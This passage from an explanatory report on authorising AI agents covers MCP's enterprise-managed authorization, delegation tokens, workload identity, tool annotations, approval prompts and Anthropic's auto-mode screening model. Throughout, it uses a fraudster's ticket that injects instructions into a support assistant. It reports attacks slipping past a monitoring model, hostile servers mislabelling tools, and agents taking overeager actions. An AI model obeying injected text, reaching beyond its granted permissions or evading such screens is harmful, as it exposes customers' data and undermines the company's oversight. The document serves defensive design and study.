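The authorization server must reject an ID-JAG if `aud` names a different server or if `client_id` doesn't match the authenticated client. A thief who copies an ID-JAG therefore can't use it without the client's credentials. The identity provider can add protection by tying the ID-JAG to a cryptographic key that only the client holds.

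The three tokens have different audiences, and none can stand in for another:

| Token | Issuer | Audience | Lifetime | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion | Identity provider | The client | Set by the identity provider | Signs the employee in and supports the request for an ID-JAG |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider | The tool server's authorization server | 5 minutes in the draft's sample response | Obtains an access token |
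| Access token | The tool server's authorization server | The tool server | 24 hours in the draft's sample response | Accompanies each request to the tool server |

These lifetimes are only examples, and companies can choose others.

The extra exchange gives the ticket system more control over access to its own data than it would have if the identity provider issued access tokens for the ticket server. Under EMA, the ticket system's authorization server can still refuse an ID-JAG or cut the list of scopes. Atlassian, which makes project-tracking and documentation software, issues its own scoped tokens after validating the identity provider's statement. The exchange also avoids sending the ID token to the ticket system, since under OpenID Connect ID tokens are intended only for the client and the issuer.

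Renewal also goes back to the identity provider. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the tool server's authorization server not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the client can present the same ID-JAG again if it is still valid. Otherwise the client needs a new one, and the identity provider applies the current policy before issuing it. The employee only has to sign in again if the client can no longer renew the identity assertion.

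### What the identity provider decides and what it never sees

The identity provider controls which employees may use which clients to reach which servers, and with which scopes. Access can depend on an employee's group or role, or on conditions such as how recently the employee signed in. For example, an administrator could let the support department's assistant read tickets and deny the finance department's assistant access to them.

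After the client has its access token, it communicates directly with the tool server. The identity provider's log might show that at 09:00 it issued an ID-JAG for the support assistant to read tickets on a particular employee's behalf. It wouldn't show which tickets the assistant then opened, or how many. Carleton promises "one auditable trail across every connector", but this trail covers only decisions about access. An investigator still needs the tool servers' logs to find out what the assistant did.

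EMA therefore doesn't stop the fraudster's ticket, which takes effect only after the identity provider has approved the connection. It doesn't stop a rug pull either, because the identity provider never receives tool descriptions and the server's approval stays in force.

Scopes could be narrower than `tickets:read`. The draft supports Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth standard for structured descriptions of permissions. One of the draft's examples allows only read access to a chat service's channels. A company could use this format to exclude certain kinds of customer record if the identity provider and the tool server could both process the description. But the administrator would still have to write the rule without knowing what future tickets will contain.

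Okta now sells a separate gateway for checking agents' individual actions. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the gateway monitors these actions as they happen and decides whether to authorise them.

### From Cross App Access to a stable extension

Parecki and McGuinness published the first draft of the design, *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, on 2 March 2024, eight months before Anthropic released MCP. Okta promoted the approach as Cross App Access (XAA). The running example in the drafts is a wiki that displays content from a chat application, with no AI involved. An AI assistant needs the same kind of permission to call a tool server.

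On 25 August 2025, the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, opened a two-week call for adoption of the draft. Justin (2025) supported it as a starting point but saw "some rough edges".

The 2025 draft of *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell) assumed that the tool server's authorization server would let the identity provider decide what users could access, and would trust the scopes in the ID-JAG. The May 2026 draft gives that server independent control over what it grants. Software vendors can therefore accept ID-JAGs more easily, because they keep their own rules, but an administrator's approval no longer guarantees access.

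MCP adopted Cross App Access as an authorisation extension in its specification of 25 November 2025, and Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* (2025) announced this the same day. Auth0, which Okta owns, described the change as moving authorisation from the individual to the organisation. The MCP project declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026.

The underlying OAuth draft has not become a standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless they are updated, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November 2026. Expiry doesn't stop software from working, but a later draft could change the rules, and products built at different times might then be incompatible.

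### Adoption by December 2026

When the extension became stable, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic had added EMA to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code supported it in preview. Carleton listed seven companies whose servers supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack was still adding support.

"Support" covers several stages of readiness. Atlassian described its feature as a private beta. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, listed six of Carleton's seven companies, all except Asana, among products still in progress and described Okta's support as early access.

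Companies that run their own identity provider had fewer options. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, had experimental support for accepting ID-JAGs, according to Posta and colleagues, but its developers were still working on support for issuing them, which a company needs to approve its employees' access to other vendors' servers. In September, Tabata and Obuchi published an account of implementing EMA in Keycloak.

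In May, Okta (2026) announced that Okta for AI Agents would work with any identity provider. On 10 November, it made support for third-party providers standard in that product and in Agent SSO, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). Companies can keep employee and agent identities with providers that support Cross App Access, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle.

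These announcements show which products offer the feature, but not how many companies have turned it on, and the extension is never active by default. Much of the praise comes from companies with products to sell, including the server makers quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*.

### Three parties have to agree

EMA works only if the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server all implement it in the same way. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol project set up an interest group to test combinations of products and record failures. Carleton of Anthropic and Parecki of Okta lead it. Under its charter, members are to list identity providers that cannot yet issue or validate ID-JAGs as specified, and propose cases for a conformance test.

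A client may have different identifiers at the identity provider and at each tool server's authorization server, and the identity provider has to put the right one in the ID-JAG. For three assistants and eight servers, it may need a list of 3 × 8 = 24 entries, which administrators must obtain from the vendors and keep current. That is far fewer than 12,000 consents. A client that uses the address of its metadata document as its identifier everywhere doesn't need such a list.

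Matching employees to accounts carries more risk. According to the MCP documentation, authorization servers should use the `sub` claim as the stable identifier and fall back on the email address for accounts that existed before EMA. If a company gives a departed employee's address to a new hire with the same name, a server that matches by email alone could connect the new hire's assistant to the old account, even though every signature is valid.

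Parecki and colleagues recommend EMA's token exchange only for confidential clients, which can keep a credential secret. Many desktop applications generally can't, because the computer's user can extract whatever they store. For these, the draft recommends the ordinary flow with its consent page.

A gateway can make the exchange for clients that don't support it. In Posta and colleagues' design, the employee signs in as usual, and agentgateway obtains both the ID-JAG and the access token. However, the sample configuration gives the gateway credentials for both the identity provider and the tool server's authorization server, so a break-in at the gateway could expose the connections of every client behind it.

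During the transition, employees will probably use some servers through EMA and others through ordinary consent. A company that wants one policy has to block ordinary consent or accept that its central record is incomplete. The identity provider wasn't involved in connections that employees approved before the change, so switching on EMA doesn't by itself cancel the refresh tokens that clients already hold for them.

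### Dependence on one identity provider

If the identity provider fails, assistants can't obtain new ID-JAGs, and they lose access to every EMA server as their access tokens expire. This happens within five minutes if the tokens last five minutes, while 24-hour tokens would outlast most failures.

An attacker who takes over the identity provider could approve new connections across the company. But companies that use single sign-on already face most of this risk, since the same attacker could sign in to the ticket system as any employee. The draft requires clients to authenticate separately, which gives some protection because the identity provider's signature alone is not enough to obtain an access token.

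According to Okta's documentation, customers need a subscription to Okta for AI Agents before they can enable token exchange for agents. The draft, one of whose three authors works for Okta's competitor Ping Identity, allows a tool server to trust several identity providers. A company could therefore change providers without replacing its tool servers, if the new provider issues ID-JAGs that those servers accept. Under Okta's November announcement, customers no longer need to move employee accounts, but they still have to buy Okta's agent products.

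### Work without a consent screen

The employee loses a chance to object. An ordinary consent page names the client and the permissions it requests, but under EMA the client is already connected after sign-in, without that page. A support employee may not know that the assistant can now send mail as well as read tickets.

Consent pages protect company data poorly because the employee often can't judge the request and has a strong incentive to approve it. An administrator who reviews a server once for 500 people can spend more time on it. But a mistake by that administrator affects all 500, whereas under individual consent some employees would not have connected the server.

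Automatic connection also makes a dangerous mix of abilities more likely. If all eight servers are available from the first sign-in, one assistant may be able to read customer records, read strangers' messages and send data out, which is the combination Willison warned against. Carleton presents basing access on users' existing groups and roles as an advantage. But those groups reflect what employees may do themselves, and an assistant that reads hostile tickets arguably needs less access. Administrators can write narrower policies for the assistant, but then they have to maintain a second set of groups.

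The change also affects requests for more permission. Under EMA, the client must not send the employee to the tool server's approval page, where an unexpected request might have alerted them to an attack. The client can instead ask the identity provider for an ID-JAG with the extra scope. If the policy allows that scope, a fraudster's ticket could lead the assistant to obtain write access without the employee noticing.

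The identity provider may require a fresh sign-in before it issues the ID-JAG. This confirms that the employee is present but doesn't explain why the assistant is requesting write access. Under EMA, clients can still show the employee the actual call before it runs, which is more informative.

### Access after revocation

The MCP documentation states that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. Revocation does immediately stop new ID-JAGs from being issued, but access tokens already issued can keep working until they expire.

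An ID-JAG issued just before the revocation can add a little more time, because the client may still exchange it for a new access token. If neither the tool server nor its authorization server hears of the revocation, the longest possible delay is

remaining access = ID-JAG lifetime + access token lifetime

The lifetimes in the draft's sample responses add up to 24 hours and 5 minutes, so an assistant could still read tickets for a full day after the company dismissed its user.

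AWS tested a stricter arrangement using Okta and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an automated French summary of AWS's account, both the ID-JAG and the access token lasted five minutes. After an administrator removed a user's assignment to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about one second, and tokens already issued expired in under five minutes. By the formula above, access could have lasted up to ten minutes if a client still held an unused ID-JAG, though clients normally exchange an ID-JAG as soon as they receive it.

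The additional steps took about 0.6 seconds of a roughly 30-second request, or 2%. That is a small delay for one agent in a test, but short-lived tokens require many more exchanges. If 500 employees kept all eight connections active through an eight-hour day, renewing each one every five minutes would require 4,000 × 96 = 384,000 exchanges, compared with 4,000 for tokens that last all day. Most employees would use far fewer connections at once. A company could also reserve the shortest lifetimes for servers that hold customer records or can send money.

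EMA starts with an employee's sign-in, so an agent that runs overnight without a user needs a different way to obtain access.

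## 2026: giving agents their own identity

An agent that sorts tickets overnight has no employee to sign in for it, so a company may give it its own account. The company can also give one to an assistant that employees use during the day. When a support employee asks about a double charge, the company can let the assistant use the employee's credentials, act for the employee under its own name, or act for itself.

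### Three log entries for one lookup

Using the employee's credentials is called impersonation. The account database receives the employee's password or token and can't tell that an agent is using it. In delegation, the request identifies both the employee and the assistant. With an independent account, it identifies only the assistant. Suppose employee U0194 asks about ticket 4821, and the assistant opens customer account 7730:

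| Arrangement | Entry in the database's log | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | `U0194 read account 7730` | Everything the employee may do |
| Delegation | `support-assistant, for U0194, read account 7730` | What both the employee and the assistant may do |
| Independent account | `support-assistant read account 7730` | Whatever the company has granted the assistant |

Delegation improves the log and also lets the company restrict the assistant more tightly than its user. Suppose the employee is a trainee who may change accounts but may not yet write to customers, while the assistant may send mail but not change accounts. The assistant should then get only the permissions they share:

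{tickets:read, accounts:read, accounts:write} ∩ {tickets:read, accounts:read, mail:send} = {tickets:read, accounts:read}

An independent account suits the overnight agent, but it can expose data if employees also question that agent. If the agent can read every department's tickets, a support employee could use it to learn the contents of a legal ticket that the ticket system would not let them open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asks how a company could determine whether a user is authorised to see an answer that an agent has compiled from several sources. An independent account also needs a human owner who will close it when the job ends.

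Most companies don't yet give their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. The rest relied on people's credentials or on shared API keys (45.6%).

### Tokens that name the employee and the agent

Companies can implement delegation through token exchange, the OAuth standard (RFC 8693) that EMA also uses to obtain an ID-JAG. The assistant sends the authorization server the employee's token and its own credential. The server returns a new token in which the `sub` (subject) claim identifies the employee and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the assistant:

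```
{
  "sub": "U0194",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "accounts.company.example",
  "scope": "accounts:read"
}
```

The account database can record both names and apply a rule such as "support staff may change accounts, but assistants acting for them may not". The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token contains only the employee's identity, so a company that adopts token exchange has to check which kind of token its authorization server issues.

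Token exchange requires a token from the employee, who may have gone home by the time the agent needs approval for a further step. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, covers this case. The agent contacts the identity provider directly, which sends a prompt to the employee's phone, and the agent receives a token if the employee approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with requests from autonomous agents. NIST compares the problem to an attack on sign-in systems in which criminals send a user prompts until the user approves one. It expects that people will also start approving requests by reflex if agents ask too often.

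For jobs that involve no employee, the MCP project offers the OAuth Client Credentials extension. The overnight agent's client authenticates to the authorization server with its own credential and receives an access token, without a browser or consent page. The MCP documentation recommends this for background services and automated workflows. Like EMA, the extension is off by default, and the client must explicitly support it. The company also has to choose the agent's scopes in advance, because nobody is there at night to approve more.

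The client still needs a credential to start with. If that credential is a secret in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can request tokens as the agent.

### Identifying the running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) can replace the stored secret. It gives identities to running programs, called workloads, and software called SPIRE issues them. When a program requests an identity, a SPIRE process on the same machine inspects the program. SPIRE can check the program's user account, its cloud machine, and the fingerprint of the container image (the package the program started from). If these match the registered values, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token for a name such as `spiffe://company.example/night-sorter`.

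An intruder's program on the same machine can't get the agent's identity simply by requesting it, because the program's container image has a different fingerprint from the agent's. SPIFFE can also distinguish two running copies of one agent, which an MCP client's metadata document cannot do. Otsuka and colleagues cite a conference talk in which the payments company Block reported using SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

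SPIFFE works better on servers than on laptops. An assistant on a laptop often runs under the employee's own account, and NIST warns that local agents are hard to include in a central register. SPIFFE also can't detect an injected instruction. If the overnight agent reads a malicious ticket, its container image stays the same and its certificate remains valid.

Two programs with SPIFFE certificates can open an encrypted connection in which each verifies the other. But if an agent's call passes through a gateway, the database behind it receives only the gateway's certificate. Under the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) drafts, the agent signs the method, address and time of each request with a private key and sends the signature with the request. Services behind the gateway can then verify where the request came from.

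A separate draft from March 2026 combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth into a design for AI agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) applies the same idea to OAuth access tokens. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. The client then signs every request with the private key, and the tool server checks both the token and the signature. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the private key.

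Malware on the agent's machine may still be able to use the key. Prompt injection still works, because the agent itself signs the resulting request. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and its project on agent identity plans to apply them.

Another OpenID Foundation standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), helps companies end access before a token expires. The identity provider notifies subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. In the EMA example, this could end access almost at once instead of after 24 hours and 5 minutes, if the ticket server subscribes and acts on the notice.

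### When one agent calls another

Suppose the support assistant asks a billing agent to confirm the double charge, and the billing agent asks a payments agent to fetch the two payments. Each agent should get only the permissions that its part of the task needs:

| Party | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Employee | `tickets:read`, `accounts:read`, `accounts:write`, `payments:read`, `payments:refund`, `mail:send` |
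| Support assistant | `tickets:read`, `accounts:read`, `payments:read`, `mail:send` |
| Billing agent | `accounts:read`, `payments:read` |
| Payments agent | `payments:read` |

Otsuka and colleagues call this principle scope attenuation. If Sₙ is the set of permissions after n steps, then Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ, so no agent can gain a permission its caller lacked. An attacker who hides an instruction in a payment's reference field might get the payments agent to read other customers' payments, but not to issue a refund.

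Within one company, the authorization server can enforce the rule through repeated token exchange. The billing agent exchanges the assistant's token for one of its own, and the server refuses any scope that the assistant's token did not include. The server can also nest one `act` claim inside another, so that the payments agent's token also lists the billing agent and the assistant. However, RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decision on only the user and the current agent, so the record of earlier agents is useful only for investigating a call.

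Chains that cross company boundaries are harder. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that lets every service in a chain verify who authorised it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If the payments agent belongs to a bank that uses a scope called `statement.view`, software has no general way to tell whether it is narrower than `payments:read`. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, had already listed delegated authority among the complex long-term questions for autonomous agents.

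Transaction Tokens, another draft specification, should help with chains inside one company. NIST says they are meant to carry the authorisation context along a chain of people and agents, so that each one passes on less authority than it received. The short-lived, signed token identifies the user and the program that started the transaction, and it can include details of the request. If the token for the double charge named account 7730, the payments service could refuse to show payments from account 7731, even though `payments:read` covers both.

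Someone still has to put the right account in the token. If the company issues the token when the employee makes the request, only the ticket number is known, so the token can't limit the lookup to one customer. If the company waits until the assistant has read the ticket, text written by a fraudster may have determined which account goes in the token. Hardy's capabilities have the same problem.

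A company could instead restrict delegation between agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency prohibits agents from passing on privileges without explicit authorisation. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) opposes bans on delegation. Karp has promoted capability security, the approach behind Hardy's remedy, for decades. A ban can backfire. If the assistant has no approved way to give the billing agent a narrow permission, its developers may have it forward the whole token, and the accounts database will then record the billing agent's actions as the assistant's.

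### The gaps in *AI Identity*, checked against MCP

In April 2026, three months before MCP's July revision, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and listed six weaknesses in the protocol's authorisation. Their account of MCP isn't always accurate; for example, they date its OAuth 2.1 support to January 2026, ten months after the revision that introduced it. The table compares their list with the rules in force since July.

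| Weakness | Under the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| An agent that signs in to a server can use all its tools | Servers must check the token on every request and can require a separate scope for each tool, but one scope may still cover them all |
| Someone can induce a tool to misuse the server's own privileges | Proxies must get consent separately for each client, but a server that uses one shared key is still exposed |
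| One server holds the combined permissions of its tools | Unchanged, because the audience check only stops a token from working at other servers |
| Records are scattered across separate tool logs | The new authorisation rules don't connect them |
| Agents can see tools they don't need | Servers may tailor the tool list to the token but don't have to |
| A tool call has no verifiable link to the approval behind it | The token shows the permission granted, but not the task it was granted for |

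The claim about access to all tools was already too strong in April, because the MCP specification had described in November 2025 how to refuse a call that lacks the required scope. The other weaknesses largely remain, though a careful server developer can reduce several of them.

Otsuka and colleagues also describe five broader gaps in agent identity, including delegation through several agents. MCP bans token passthrough, but when a server calls the next service with its own token, MCP doesn't require that token to identify the employee or the earlier agents.

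A company also can't be sure that a credential belongs to one particular agent. Hundreds of copies can present the same credential, and a hijacked agent's credential still passes every check. The July revision ties a client's registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so they can't be used with another one, but it doesn't distinguish between copies of an agent.

The governance gap lies in the agents that companies don't monitor. Otsuka and colleagues cite a Gravitee survey in which organisations report 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitor or secure 47.1% of them on average. They call this a near-twofold gap, but the figures measure different things. A company could reasonably feel confident if it monitors the half of its agents that handle sensitive data. The more convincing argument is that strict identity rules can drive employees to use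 unapproved agents outside the company's logs. The July revision has little effect on this, because authorisation is still optional and local servers don't use it.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that verification overhead could grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent communicates with every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950. Few companies would connect their agents this way. The three agents handling the double charge have only two connections. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody has measured the overhead for large groups of agents. The July revision removed the opening handshake, but servers still have to check a token with every request.

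The July revision leaves the last gap, intent, open because a valid token still can't show why an agent made a call. Otsuka and colleagues argue that engineering alone cannot close any of the five gaps. That is plausible for intent but less so for delegation, where they themselves mostly propose new protocols.

### NIST's agent identity project

Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents in a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. They invited comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM. Companies use SCIM to create and remove accounts across many systems, and could also use it for agents.

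The project would cover agents inside organisations, such as those that assist staff, analyse security data or deploy software. It would initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. NIST intends to publish a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory.

Many of the paper's questions concern problems the existing standards leave open. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it. They also ask how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

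The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. In an August blog post drawing on these comments, NIST reports that companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates the agent. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

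The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, but the project was still being planned in late 2026. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI), lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page still calls the project "potential" and says a draft project description is yet to come. Galluzzo's announcement also calls the demonstration "planned".

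### The dispute over existing standards

NIST argues in the August post that today's identity standards are "the foundation" for secure agents. Companies can already use them to replace shared passwords and permanent keys with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. But NIST expects the standards to evolve and acknowledges that moving to modern authorisation systems does not automatically solve the problem of broad access.

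Several commenters disagreed with the post's emphasis. In a published response titled "Identity Is Not Authority", David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that a system should check each consequential action against recognised authority before carrying it out, and refuse if it can't establish that authority. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can drift from the purpose it was authorised for even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. A third wrote that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach.

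Some critics reject the existing foundation for agent identity. A commenter from the company Hushmesh called for a new architecture that would link agents, people and authority cryptographically, arguing that each agent otherwise inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it. Otsuka and colleagues want designers to start from first principles, since an agent is easy to copy, may respond differently to the same input and has no legal standing.

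Other responses fall between these positions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies answering a separate NIST request about agent security broadly regarded the agency's digital identity guidelines as the foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026) said in its response that the identity systems organisations have deployed do not match the fine-grained control that people and agents expect.

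The fraudster's ticket supports the critics' narrower claim. If the assistant uses delegation, SPIFFE and DPoP, the account database can verify that the right program is acting for the right employee with a token that hasn't been stolen, but it will still return the wrong customer's record. The log will be more useful afterwards because an investigator can see that the assistant opened the record and look for the ticket that prompted it.

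This doesn't show that companies need to replace the existing standards. A service that checks individual actions also needs to identify the calling agent and whoever it is acting for, and OAuth and SPIFFE can provide that information. Some of the critics are promoting their own products, and their comments include no test results.

Otsuka and colleagues propose continuously updating a confidence score by comparing an agent's declared role with its observed behaviour. This might detect an assistant that suddenly opens 400 accounts, but a single wrong lookup would resemble ordinary support work. Forbes's rule could stop that lookup only if the company had already specified which account the assistant was allowed to open for ticket 4821.

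## 2026: permissions for individual tool actions

Software can block the wrong lookup for ticket 4821 only if someone has specified which lookup is right. The permission must be narrow enough to separate one customer's account from another's, and the software must check it on every call.

### From whole servers to single records

A company can set an agent's permissions at four levels. The table applies each one to the support assistant and the account server.

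| Level | Example of a rule | What a fraudster's ticket can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The assistant may use the account server | Any call to any of its tools |
| Tool | The assistant may call `find_account` but not `merge_accounts` | A lookup of any customer |
| Operation | The assistant may read accounts but not change or delete them | A lookup of any customer |
| Record or argument | The assistant may open only the account of the person who wrote the ticket | A lookup of the fraudster's own account |

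Tool-level and operation-level permissions differ when one tool can perform several operations. A `manage_account` tool might read, update or delete an account depending on one argument, so permission to call it covers all three operations unless a rule also checks that argument. OAuth scopes, such as `tickets:read`, are usually no more specific than the operation.

Some services already apply permissions to individual records. According to Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, every tool call on the company's hosted MCP server runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, including limits on which records and fields that user can see. The assistant therefore can't see more than the user can. But support employees can usually open any customer's account, so these permissions don't limit the assistant to the records it needs for its current task.

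A policy for the double charge could read as follows:

- The assistant may read ticket 4821 and no other ticket.
- It may open an account only if the account's registered email address is the address that sent the ticket.
- It may send a reply to the author of ticket 4821. Refuse any other recipient.
- Refuse every other call.

The recipient rule stops a poisoned tool description from redirecting the reply to an attacker. It does not stop a fraudster who wrote the ticket, because that person is the permitted recipient. The account rule stops the fraudster, because the victim's account has a different address. If the fraudster forges the victim's address as the sender, the assistant will open the victim's account, but the reply will go to the victim.

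Both rules depend on software taking the author's address from the ticket system's record. If the model supplies the address, text in the ticket can change it. The company could also enforce the recipient rule by replacing `send_reply` with a version that accepts a ticket number and a message but no recipient. The server would then use the ticket number to look up the author's address.

### Labels that servers put on their tools

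MCP lets a server describe the risks of its tools through annotations, optional labels that the protocol has included since March 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that affect how a client treats a tool:

| Annotation | What it describes | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
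| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after an error if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Check its output for untrusted text if true |

A client that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But many servers omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

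Even accurate labels can mislead a client that checks only one of them. `read_ticket` changes nothing, so a client may run it without asking, but the call brings the fraudster's text into the model's context. `openWorldHint` covers that danger, but no annotation on a single tool can show whether the whole session has the combination of abilities that Willison warned against.

The harder problem is that the server writes its own annotations, so a hostile server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the MCP community first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use one that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

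A company can reasonably use the labels on its own account server to decide which calls need approval, but the labels on a server that an employee found online are only the operator's claims. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients don't make this distinction and trust any server that has been installed. The post advises developers to use network controls or a sandbox where they need a guarantee.

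In March 2026, no MCP client showed tool annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on. The MCP community was considering five proposals for more annotations, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

### Approval prompts and how people answer them

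An approval prompt shows an employee a tool call before the application executes it. Because the employee knows what they asked for, they can catch a reply addressed to a stranger or an attempt to delete an account during a billing query, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake by the model. This works only if the prompt includes the relevant facts. For example, "Open account 7730?" doesn't show whether the account belongs to the person who wrote the ticket.

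Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

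If the support assistant makes three calls for each ticket, an employee who approves every call will see the fiftieth prompt during the seventeenth ticket. The employee may be more careful than the testers, who weren't protecting their own projects or real customers. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic screening as the default. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people who see frequent prompts learn to approve without reading.

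Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and some of these rules cover every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Employees may therefore see no prompts even if their company adds them to improve security.

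### Approving a plan, or asking a second model

Having the employee approve a whole plan at once can reduce the number of prompts. For the double charge, the plan might be to read ticket 4821, open its author's account, compare the two payments and reply to the author. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" of this kind as a possible remedy for consent fatigue.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently examine plans more closely. But a developer may reject a plan because its design is poor, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often plan review prevents a dangerous action. An approved plan also offers little protection unless software prevents the agent from departing from it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

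In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model screens the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them within the project are exempt. For most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, the screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the screening model to make a bad decision, and the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. A separate check scans tool results for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

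The screening model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the case again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
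| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable but causes it to miss more overeager actions, about nine of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

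Auto mode still did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so a system that used both would have stopped 943. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

Outside testers found that new attacks could get past the screen. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the screen in response, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%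 without the screen, so this test had little room to show an improvement.

A screen of this design would probably miss the fraudster's ticket. If the employee writes "Handle ticket 4821", the screening model receives a call to read the ticket, a call to find an account by email address and a reply. It doesn't receive the ticket's contents, so it can't distinguish the victim's address from any other customer's. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injections. It gives the example of an agent using a job number that the user never mentioned, where the screening model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

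### Progent: rules that the agent cannot change alone

Software can apply a written policy without consulting a person or a model about each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, states conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. A simplified version of one rule for the double charge would be:

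```
allow send_reply when recipient == "j.lee@mail.example"
```

In Progent, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try another way to finish the task.

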